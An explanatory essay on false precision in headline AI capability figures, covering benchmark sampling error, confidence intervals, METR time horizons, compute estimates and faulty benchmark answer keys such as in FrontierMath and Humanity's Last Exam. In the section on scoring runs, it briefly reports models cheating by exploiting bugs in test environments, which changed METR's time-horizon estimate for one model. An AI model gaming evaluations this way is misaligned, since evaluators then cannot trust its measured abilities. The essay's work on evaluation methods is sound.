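# False precision in headline AI capability numbers and how their derivation gets lost

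## What headline AI numbers claim and what false precision means

A headline number is a single figure that someone quotes on its own to describe how capable an AI system is or how fast AI is improving, such as "98% on FrontierMath" or "AI can do a week's work". The data, choices and calculations that produced the number are its derivation, and they nearly always leave some doubt about the true value. False precision means stating a figure more exactly than that evidence allows. Sometimes the people who first publish a number do this, but often it happens later, when somebody copies the figure without its range. The figure's provenance (the record of who measured it, when, on what version and how) tends to get lost at the same time.

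### Scores, horizons and compute

Most of the numbers in question are benchmark scores, time horizons or estimates of training compute.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a system solves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's September 2026 announcement, reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a very hard mathematics benchmark. Latent.Space's newsletter post *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on launch day, gives the same result as 97.6%. The figures agree, since 97.6 rounds to 98, but a reader who sees both a month later cannot tell whether one is a rounding of the other or the result of a second test. The announcement also describes the benchmark as saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that it no longer separates them.

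An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which a statistical model predicts the system has a given chance of success, usually 50% or 80%. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR updated its results in November 2026 in a post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Press coverage of the update put GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about one working week and reported that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

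Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. It measures an input to training and does not directly measure the model's skill. In mid-2026, Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (a 5 followed by 26 zeros).

### Some vocabulary

Suppose a tester draws 100 questions at random from a huge pool, and a model gets 80 right. The 80% is a point estimate, a single best value given without a range. Another 100 questions from the same pool might have given 76% or 83%. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, which is the score that endless sampling would give. Here it is about 4 percentage points. Going two standard errors in each direction gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 72% to 88%. The 95% means that if the tester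 repeated this many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value.

People sometimes quote a range with the headline number. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows roughly fivefold a year, and gives the 90% interval of 4 to 6 times alongside that figure.

Intervals matter most when someone compares two scores. Epoch AI ran one open model, gpt-oss, on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and sampling settings, and the averages ranged from 74% to 80%. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so six points is about twelve questions. The differences were not statistically significant, which means chance could have produced them.

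Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which means the model may recall an answer it could not have worked out. The scaffold is the software around a model during a test, including its prompts, tools and retry rules. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold alone changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

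A human baseline is the measured or estimated human performance with which testers compare a model's score. For time horizons, the baseline supplies the unit of measurement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. These professionals lack the background of someone who does the job every day, so METR thinks its times are probably longer than that person would need. For some tasks, METR has no reliable timing and uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.

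### Four faults

The simplest form of false precision is reporting too many digits. If a model answers 31 of 40 questions correctly and a press release reports 77.5%, the arithmetic is right, but the 95% interval runs from about 65% to 90%, so the ".5" carries no information about the model. Compute estimates have the same problem. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods, derives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP for the image model ImageGPT by assuming that the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed. Typical large runs reach 30% to 50%, and at 50% the same calculation gives 1.35 × 10²². Epoch grades its confidence in its estimates, but even the best grade allows for an error of a factor of three in either direction.

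A number can also suggest false precision by omitting its range, even if it has a sensible number of digits. Suppose a tester publishes a time horizon of 10 hours with an interval of 4 to 40, and a consultant's slide lists "Model B: 10 hours" just above "Model C: 14 hours". The slide is accurate, but there is almost no support for ranking Model C ahead of Model B. Something close to this happened with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, when METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she did not take the specific number literally. The test suite had few very long tasks, and the human times for many of those were guesses. The newsletter Understanding AI quoted METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it,"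 and pointed out that visitors to METR's chart could find the interval by hovering over the model's dot.

False precision is harder to spot when a score comes with a range that covers only some of the errors. For example, a model might score 82%, plus or minus 3 points, on 600 questions. The 3 points account for chance in which questions the tester drew. If the answer key is wrong on 30 of them, the score could be off by as much as 5 points, which the range does not account for. Such a range may be worse than none, because a reader who sees "plus or minus" reasonably assumes that someone has dealt with the uncertainty.

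METR's intervals leave out one source of uncertainty because its analysis treats the human time for each task as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in those times, and the intervals grew by a modest 14%. A systematic error in the times as large as the usual spread between people would have a bigger effect, moving every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times shifted by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the pace of improvement seems more reliable than any one model's figure in hours. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether harder tasks had stronger human testers, a bias that might change the pace too.

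The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed.

Finally, a figure can be a precise measure of something other than what the reader takes it to mean. Suppose a model scores 91.3% on 5,000 multiple-choice law questions, with an accurate answer key and a narrow confidence interval, and a manager concludes that it can do 91% of a junior lawyer's work. Adding decimal places or widening the interval would not correct his mistake, because the score measures how often the model answers such questions correctly, not how much of a junior lawyer's work it can do.

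Time horizons are more prone to this misreading than most figures. A two-hour horizon does not mean that a system can work alone for two hours; METR notes that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete. It also does not mean that the system has an even chance of success on each two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

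Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. That figure refers to the length of tasks AI can complete, and doubling the length of a task does not always make it harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold gain.

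Even the best models can score well on tests and still fall well short at the work those tests seem to represent. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a similar result from METR's November update. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

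### From test to citation

An AI capability number passes through roughly eight stages on its way to a policy document: tasks, runs, scoring, statistical model, publication, summary, headline and citation. A time horizon is a useful example of what people can know about a number at each stage.

Deriving a headline number starts with the tasks. The evaluator knows how every task is worded, which fields the tasks come from (for METR, mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity), and which human times were measured and which were guessed. The evaluator then runs the model on the tasks. METR runs six attempts at each task, about a thousand in all, and records the model version, the scaffold, the limits on time and output, and anything that broke. Breakages can change which tasks a score covers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems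 in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure issues.

Scoring those records as successes or failures takes judgment. METR's reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, such as a model exploiting a bug in the test environment to get the answer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. Anyone working at this stage can see that the same runs could produce several different numbers.

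METR then reduces the results to one number. It fits a curve that gives the chance of success at each task length, and the horizon is the length where the curve crosses 50%. This step produces the point estimate and its confidence interval, and it can also introduce mistakes. In March 2026 METR corrected one that had affected its published measurements, so it can matter when someone copied a horizon.

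When METR publishes a time-horizon estimate, readers can still find nearly all the information behind it. METR puts the estimate, the interval, the analysis code, the raw data and a list of common misreadings in one place. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time.

Writers summarizing an AI result typically have room for the model's name, the figure and a sentence about the method, and a headline has room for less. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, covered METR's November update for the news site Paktechstan. The body of the article is fairly careful, separating tasks with checkable answers from tasks that need judgment and mentioning that most human times in the new suite are estimates. But it takes the figure of a working week from another outlet's report, and neither the headline nor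 the text gives the success rate for that figure, though a week at 50% is a very different claim from a week at 80%.

By the time an official cites the figure, the document may contain only a number and a reference, and the reference may lead to a summary rather than the original publication. Nobody can work out a missing uncertainty interval from the point estimate alone, but the official can look it up in the original publication if the references still lead there.

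### What depends on these numbers

Some legal questions depend on headline AI numbers. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, and Epoch AI lists the model Aramco Metabrain AI at 1.1 × 10²⁵, with the label "Low-precision". If that estimate is 10% too high, the model does not exceed the threshold.

Forecasters also build on headline numbers. METR estimated in November 2026 that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) quoted that range in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They then combined the central figure with METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up, and concluded that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of their earlier scenario, AI 2027. All of them now expect AI that can replace a company's human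 researchers to arrive in 2027. They state the five-month figure without a range, although METR gave one for the estimate behind it.

Public opinion shifts on thin evidence. Five days after METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, Coast FM said the mood around the graph had gone "from feverish to panicked". The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reported that technology optimists read the chart as proof that human-level AI is close, people worried about safety read it as a sign of catastrophe, and chief executives were changing strategy because of it. The chart does not measure job losses or the likelihood of an AI takeover.

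Dropping the uncertainty can just as easily make people complacent. Two models that both score 98% on a saturated benchmark look equal but may differ widely in ability. A period with no new results on METR's chart may only mean that nobody has finished the measurements, and METR warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. A result with a wide interval still deserves attention. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, after seeing the noisy 12-hour estimate, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

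Corrections to headline numbers can have the same faults. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that projections from METR's chart greatly overstate what AI does in real work. By his calculation, the projections at 80% success are 33 times higher than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times higher than Google's. He may well be right about the direction, but the ratios compare horizons he inferred from a different index with internal figures from two companies, and that comparison hardly supports two significant digits. A day later, Faisal repeated the ratios as "33 and 41" but named Google before OpenAI, so a reader who matches them in order assigns each ratio to the wrong company.

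## Sampling error in benchmark scores

A benchmark score is an average over a limited number of questions, so it depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. Statisticians call this sampling error. It is the easiest uncertainty in a score to calculate, because you can estimate it roughly from just the score and the number of questions.

### The standard error of a score

Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, and suppose that the model would get a fraction p of all such questions right. On any one question, its result is 1 − p above p with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. The average squared difference, known as the variance, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). If the questions are independent of each other, their variances add up, so the number of right answers on n questions has a variance of np(1 − p). The score is that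 number divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². This leaves p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is the square root:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Since p is unknown, testers use the observed score in its place. For a score of 85% on 198 questions (the length of GPQA-Diamond), the formula gives a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/198) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5 points, on either side of the score, from about 80% to 90%.

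*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) presents this formula for people who test language models, along with corrections for grouped questions, repeated runs and comparisons between models. It suggests reporting the number of questions and the standard error with every score.

Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. Measuring an 85% score to within 1 point either way takes about 4,900 questions. Hard benchmarks are usually much shorter because experts have to write the questions and their time is expensive.

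### Small tests and near-perfect scores

GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 is a high score on a short test. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, lists 43 problems. Two are public, and Epoch AI normally reports scores on the 41 private ones. OpenAI doesn't state how many problems it used, but 40 out of 41 is 97.6%, while 42 out of 43 is 97.7%. Two other scores in OpenAI's table, 87.8% and 73.2%, also match whole numbers of problems out of 41. GPT-5.6 Sol's 83.0% does not (34 out of 41 is 82.9%), so OpenAI may have calculated it differently.

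Astra therefore very probably missed one problem, and each problem is worth 2.4 points. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), published by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, gave Claude Fable 5's score as 90.2%, while OpenAI's table has 87.8%. The two scores differ by only one problem, 37 versus 36.

The usual formula doesn't work well for a score like Astra's. It gives an interval from 92.8% to 102.3%, which extends above the maximum possible score of 100%. If Astra had solved all 41 problems, the formula would have given a standard error of zero, even though a perfect score on 41 problems doesn't prove that the model would never fail.

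The formula treats chance error as symmetrical, but a score near 100% has much more room to fall than to rise. It also calculates the interval's width from the observed score, so a model that gets lucky near the top of the scale receives both an inflated score and a narrow interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured the effect by simulation. They picked true success rates at random, generated artificial test results for each, and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the "95%" intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and less often on shorter tests.

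Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval (1927) for simple cases like this. It contains every true success rate that would make the observed score unsurprising, meaning within 1.96 standard errors of that rate. For Astra's 97.6% on 41 problems, the interval runs from 87.4% to 99.6%. If the true rate were 87.4%, the standard error would be 5.2 points, and Astra's score would be 1.96 standard errors above the true rate. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely gives almost the same range, 87.4% to 99.4%.

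| Model | Tier 4 score | Problems solved, out of 41 | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 | 87.4% to 99.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 36 | 74.5% to 94.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30 | 58.1% to 84.3% |

So a model that scores 98% on this test might fail one in eight similar problems, or fewer than one in 200. The interval is still narrow enough to show large improvements. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, and sampling error cannot explain the rise to 97.6%.

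### Grouped questions and repeated runs

All these intervals assume that the questions are independent, and in many benchmarks they are not. A reading test may ask 15 questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will get several of them wrong. The test then provides less information than the same number of independent questions would.

Miller borrows a correction from the social sciences, the clustered standard error. For each pair of questions about the same passage, the tester subtracts the average score from each result and multiplies the two differences. If right answers tend to cluster within passages, most of these products are positive, and adding them to the variance widens the interval.

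The correction can be large. When Miller applied it to results from Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, about what 1,000 independent questions would give. On MGSM, which repeats the same school mathematics questions in several languages, the error nearly doubled. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only a tenth, so a test's format doesn't reveal how large the correction will be. Bowyer and colleagues found that on small tests even the corrected intervals were too narrow.

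Language models also pick their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next. The score from a single run therefore depends on chance in both the choice of questions and the model's answers. Averaging several runs reduces only the variation from the answers.

Miller considers a case where the questions range evenly in difficulty, from ones the model never solves to ones it always solves. On a test of 198 such questions, the standard error would be 3.6 points after one run and 2.2 points after ten. More runs could never bring the error below 2.1 points, because the 198 questions would stay the same. A careless tester might treat the ten runs as 1,980 separate questions and report an error of 1.1 points, half the correct figure.

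Some testers turn down the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks words, so that every run gives the same answers. Miller advises against this. In one of his examples, a question the model would get right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a question it would get right 40% of the time becomes one it always gets wrong. The resulting score is no more precise than one from a single ordinary run, and extra runs can no longer improve it.

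Two runs can also get the same score by solving partly different problems. Epoch AI's post *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, with different scaffolds, on an older version of the test that had 48 private problems. The model solved six problems in each run, or 13%. Only four were the same, so the two runs together solved eight, or 17%.

Anyone quoting a score needs to know how many attempts the model had. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what compiled software does, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. A reader who compares Astra's 99.2% with another model's single-attempt score will be misled.

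### Comparing two models

People mostly use scores to compare models, and the difference between two scores contains the errors of both. If the scores come from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores. Suppose model A scores 85% and model B scores 81%, each on its own set of 198 questions. The difference is 4 points, with a margin of error of about ±7.4 points, so B could still be the better model.

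If both models answer the same questions, the tester can get a smaller margin of error with a paired comparison, which uses the difference between the models on each question. Some questions are hard for nearly every model, and a test with an unusual number of them lowers both scores without much effect on the gap. The formula becomes √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B), where r is the correlation between the two models' results. With a correlation of 0.5, the margin in the example shrinks from 7.4 points to 5.2. That still isn't enough to separate A from B, but the paired comparison requires no extra data.

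When answers are simply right or wrong, only the questions that one model solved and the other missed can distinguish the two. Astra solved 40 of the Tier 4 problems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 36, assuming that both scores come from single runs on the same 41 problems. If Fable also missed the one problem that Astra missed, then the models differed on four problems, all solved by Astra. If the models were equally good, each of those four results would be like a coin toss, and four tosses all land the same way one time in eight. If Fable solved the problem that Astra missed, the split is five to one, which is even weaker evidence that Astra is better. Either way, the gap of almost 10 points is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, although the 24-point gap between Astra and Claude Opus 5 easily is.

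A tester can work out in advance how large a gap a benchmark is likely to detect. Under assumptions Miller considers reasonable, a benchmark needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points. With 198 questions and one run per model, the gap would have to be 13.2 points for the same chance of detection. Ten runs per model reduce that to 7.5 points, still larger than most of the gaps companies advertise between leading models.

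He also shows how easily a table of scores can mislead, using two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought leads by about 3 points on both a coding test and a multilingual mathematics test, while Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a third test, MATH. Only Galleon's lead is statistically significant, because MATH has 5,000 questions, yet most readers would pick Dreadnought for winning two tests out of three.

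### Many comparisons and uncertain ranks

A leaderboard of nine models allows 36 pairwise comparisons. If all nine were equally good, and somebody tested every pair at the 5% level, they would on average find about two "significant" differences that were due only to chance. To prevent this, statisticians require stronger evidence for each difference. A common method, Holm's correction, ranks the pairs from strongest evidence to weakest. The first pair must pass at 5% divided by 36, the next at 5% divided by 35, and so on until one fails.

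*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper about a software package for these calculations, compares nine models' published scores on MMLU, a 14,042-question multiple-choice test of general knowledge. After Holm's correction for multiple comparisons, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant, including the 0.8-point gap between the top two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

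All three gaps are larger than two standard errors and would have passed without the correction. Chandrahas had only the overall scores, so he could not make a paired comparison, and he describes three as an upper limit. Still, the result shows that even 14,000 questions may not be enough to rank models that score within about a point of each other, and most of the benchmarks that companies now advertise are far shorter.

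Reporting the best of several results tends to overstate a model's score. OpenAI notes under its tables that the scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the highest score across settings for how long the model thinks. Suppose a model is equally good at five settings, and luck typically moves each score by 1.5 points. The highest of the five will on average be about 1.7 points too high. An ordinary confidence interval around that maximum doesn't correct for the selection.

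A model's rank is usually less certain than its score, because it also depends on every other model's score. On GPQA-Diamond, OpenAI's table has GPT-6 Astra at 96.0%, Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 94.6%, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 at 93.7%, and Claude Fable 5 at 92.6%. If Gemini had missed four more questions, its score would have dropped by 2 points, which is within sampling error, and its rank from second to fifth.

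In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) calculate confidence intervals for the ranks themselves by comparing every pair of models. If two models are significantly better than model X and four are significantly worse, X's interval runs from third place to fifth from the bottom.

One analysis covered 15 models that had answered MMLU questions in 57 subjects, with 100 different wordings of the prompt. Counting every answer as a separate observation gave each model one definite rank. Treating the 57 subjects as a sample of those MMLU might have covered made the models' intervals overlap, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. Changes in wording mattered much less. In virology, hardly any of the models differed significantly from each other.

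Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared the top 20 models on each of ten public leaderboards in language, vision, audio and other fields. For each pair of models, Oh checked whether the gap was more than tiny compared with the variation between tasks, whether the leader won on more than 60% of tasks, and whether the order survived the removal of a fifth of the tasks. The leader failed at least one check in more than half of the comparisons. On MMLU, failures were most common among the top ten models, where companies are most likely to claim a record. Not all of these failures are due to sampling error. A model can have a truly higher average and still lose on most tasks if it wins the others by a wide margin. Oh's objection is to the claim that such a model is better in general.

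### Missing and misleading error bars

Most benchmark papers leave these calculations out. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review doesn't cover company announcements, but OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra have no error bars either.

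Companies have recently begun to add error bars to their charts, often without explaining what the bars mean. Arawjo (2026) points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that most of these bars extend one standard error each way. Such a range contains the true value only about 68% of the time, but readers tend to treat it as nearly certain to do so. If a chart shows 82% with a one-standard-error bar from 79% to 85%, the 95% interval is about 76% to 88%.

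Whether error bars show 95% intervals or single standard errors matters most when readers check whether two bars overlap. Suppose two models have independent scores with equal standard errors, and their bars just touch. Between equally good models, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the bars are 95% intervals, but about 16% of the time if they are single standard errors. The two charts would look identical, so readers need a label to tell which kind of bar they show.

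Arawjo gives several examples. Scale AI, a data company that runs leaderboards, labels its error bars only as a "range". Google DeepMind has reported accuracy plus or minus a standard error. Epoch AI labels its bars as standard errors in only two views of its interactive chart. METR was the only organisation he found that used 95% intervals and labelled them, though its bars were barely visible.

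Anthropic has described its error bars as coming from "bootstrap sampling within problems". A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results. If Anthropic resampled only the attempts at each problem and kept the problems fixed, its bars reflect random variation between attempts but not the uncertainty from the choice of problems. Doubling such a bar doesn't give the full interval.

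### When a test is not a sample

Every model tested on the private part of FrontierMath Tier 4 gets the same 41 problems, which are not a random sample from a larger collection. One could argue that Astra's score of 40 out of 41 is therefore an exact count with no sampling error.

A claim about a fixed list of problems needs no confidence interval. In September 2026, for example, Epoch AI announced that AI had solved every problem in Tier 4 at least once. henry explains that this counts attempts by different models at different times, with Astra supplying the last missing solution. A company that wants a model to fill in 60 standard forms and tests it on all 60 doesn't need a confidence interval either.

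Even on a fixed set of questions, chance variation in a model's answers makes the next run's score uncertain. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, the standard error for one run on a fixed set of 198 questions is 2.9 points, compared with 3.6 points if the questions are treated as a sample. Averaging ten runs reduces the 2.9 points to 0.9, and with enough runs the error approaches zero.

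People who quote a benchmark score usually want to know how good the model is at a subject such as mathematics or science, and other questions would have tested that equally well. Miller therefore treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from an imaginary, infinite pool of similar ones. Treating the questions as a sample rather than a fixed set can change the conclusion, as it did when Neuhof and Benjamini's definite ranks became overlapping ones.

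The weakness of Miller's approach is that benchmark authors rarely choose questions at random. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of benchmarks used any random sampling. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the Tier 4 problems about their own specialities, and each problem needs an answer that a computer can check. The interval of 87.4% to 99.6% is therefore a fair guess at how Astra would do if the same kind of people wrote another 41 problems in the same way, but it does not cover other kinds of mathematics. henry reports that Astra solved 2 out of 68 problems on FrontierMath Erdős, where a model has to write a complete, computer-checked proof for an open problem.

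## Faulty questions, contamination and test settings

The confidence interval around a benchmark score covers only sampling error, because it is calculated as if every answer were marked correctly. Suppose a model can answer 90% of the questions in a subject and takes a test of 1,000 of them, but the answer key is wrong on 10%. If the model's correct answers to those questions are marked wrong, it will score about 81%, with a 95% interval of 78.6% to 83.4%. The interval excludes the true value of 90%, and a longer test would only narrow it around 81%.

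Contamination and unusual test settings have the same effect. They move the score itself, and adding questions doesn't move it back.

### The FrontierMath audit

When Epoch AI first released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty because of ambiguous wording or mistakes in the answer key or checking script. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025) repeated that estimate. By then Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, but it assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious.

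The post used that 10% to estimate how many problems were too hard for the models of the time. Across all the runs Epoch AI had collected, models had solved 165 (57%) of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once. Epoch AI guessed that with more runs, this share would level off below 70%. With another 10% set aside for errors, about 20% of the problems seemed out of reach.

Corrections began to affect scores in January 2026. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists two faulty Tier 4 problems. One had a faulty grader, and regrading gave credit to five model versions. The other had a mistake in its wording, and two models solved it after Epoch AI fixed the mistake. GPT-5.2 Pro got both problems right, which is worth about 4 percentage points on a 48-problem test.

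In May, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. Human reviewers then went through them, and Epoch AI released version 2 on June 12, 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes "small but critical errors" in 42% of the original problems, which is higher than the May figure and six times the first estimate. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the counts behind that percentage.

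| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Left in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Scores rose for all models, but their ranking stayed much the same. That makes sense if most of the errors had lowered every strong model's score equally. Claude Fable 5 led version 2 at its release, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

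The audit badly weakens the October estimate of what models could not solve. At that time, 125 of the private problems in Tiers 1–3 had not been solved by any model, and the audit later found errors in 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers. The totals don't show how many problems are in both groups, but many of the unsolved ones may have counted as unsolved only because the answer key was wrong.

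The 19 faulty Tier 4 problems do little to weaken the evidence of rapid progress. Even if no model could have scored on any of them, the best score in July 2025 would rise only from about 5% of the whole test to about 8% of the sound problems, far below GPT-6 Astra's 97.6%.

### Why hard tests collect wrong answers

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions in many subjects, has had similar trouble. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, checked the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that about 29% of the answers conflicted directly with peer-reviewed evidence. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of this element, and it may not be a gas.

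The exam's makers ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The gap between 18% and 29% depends partly on what counts as an error, since specialists can dispute an answer without being able to prove it wrong. Reviewers later went through the whole exam with help from AI models, confirmed 668 questions as correct without changes, and began repairing others.

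The exam's makers probably made the problem worse by keeping only questions that leading models had failed, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong. Suppose experts submit 100 questions, 5 of them with wrong keys, and the models can answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter keeps 19 of the 95 sound questions and all 5 faulty ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%.

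People still quote scores on this exam to a tenth of a point. OpenAI's September 2026 table has GPT-6 Astra at 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0%, both with tools. Errors in the answer key probably lower both scores, but the table doesn't show whether they do so equally.

### Small error rates and large changes in rank

A much smaller share of faulty questions can change how models rank on an easy test. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems that most models now answer almost perfectly, and about 5% of its questions are invalid. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before an earlier team revised the test, and second afterwards.

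Such a jump is possible because the strongest models get nearly all the sound questions right, so the faulty ones determine their ranking. For example, a test might have 950 sound questions and 50 faulty ones. Model A solves every sound question and happens to match the wrong answer key on 10 faulty ones, for a score of 96%. Model B solves 940 sound questions and matches the wrong key on 30 faulty ones, for 97%. Without the faulty questions, A scores 100% and B scores 98.9%.

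Truong and colleagues looked for faulty questions in nine benchmarks by studying which models got each question right. Models that do well on the rest of a test should usually do better on a sound question than models that do badly, so a question may be faulty if the pattern is reversed. The team gave the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark to reviewers, including doctors, a specialist in mathematics testing and a native Thai speaker. On the worst benchmark, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real flaws.

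Some flaws gave the weaker model a higher score. A safety benchmark included a slang request for a story about a scheming "bird", meaning a woman, and models that wrote about actual birds scored better. In a Thai exam, scanning software misread the numeral seven as three, so the correct answer was missing from the options. Some chemistry questions in MMLU lost their correct option when somebody cut the choices from five to four.

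With GSM8K, the grading software was a bigger problem than the questions. The team examined the first 100 questions as graded by one public leaderboard and found about 30 invalid, 28 of them because of grading faults. The grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so the same answers would have scored differently under a different grader.

The method assumes that the test measures one underlying ability, so a good question about an unusual skill can look suspicious. It also needs results from many different models, and the team recommends 60 to 80.

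Stanford's publicity changed what both of the main numbers describe. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) says that 5% of thousands of benchmarks could have serious flaws, and Stanford University's *Researchers work to squash ‘fantastic bugs’ hidden in AI benchmarks* makes the same claim under its headline. In the paper, the 5% refers to questions in GSM8K, and the team studied only nine benchmarks. Both articles also give 84% as the method's precision across all nine, but it was the highest of nine results.

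### Programming tests that reject working code

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. The model gets a description of the bug and the code as it was before the repair. Tests that the model can't see then check its fix. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems and OpenAI had kept 500. For a while, the benchmark was the standard measure of models' programming ability.

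OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the benchmark caused the slow progress. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

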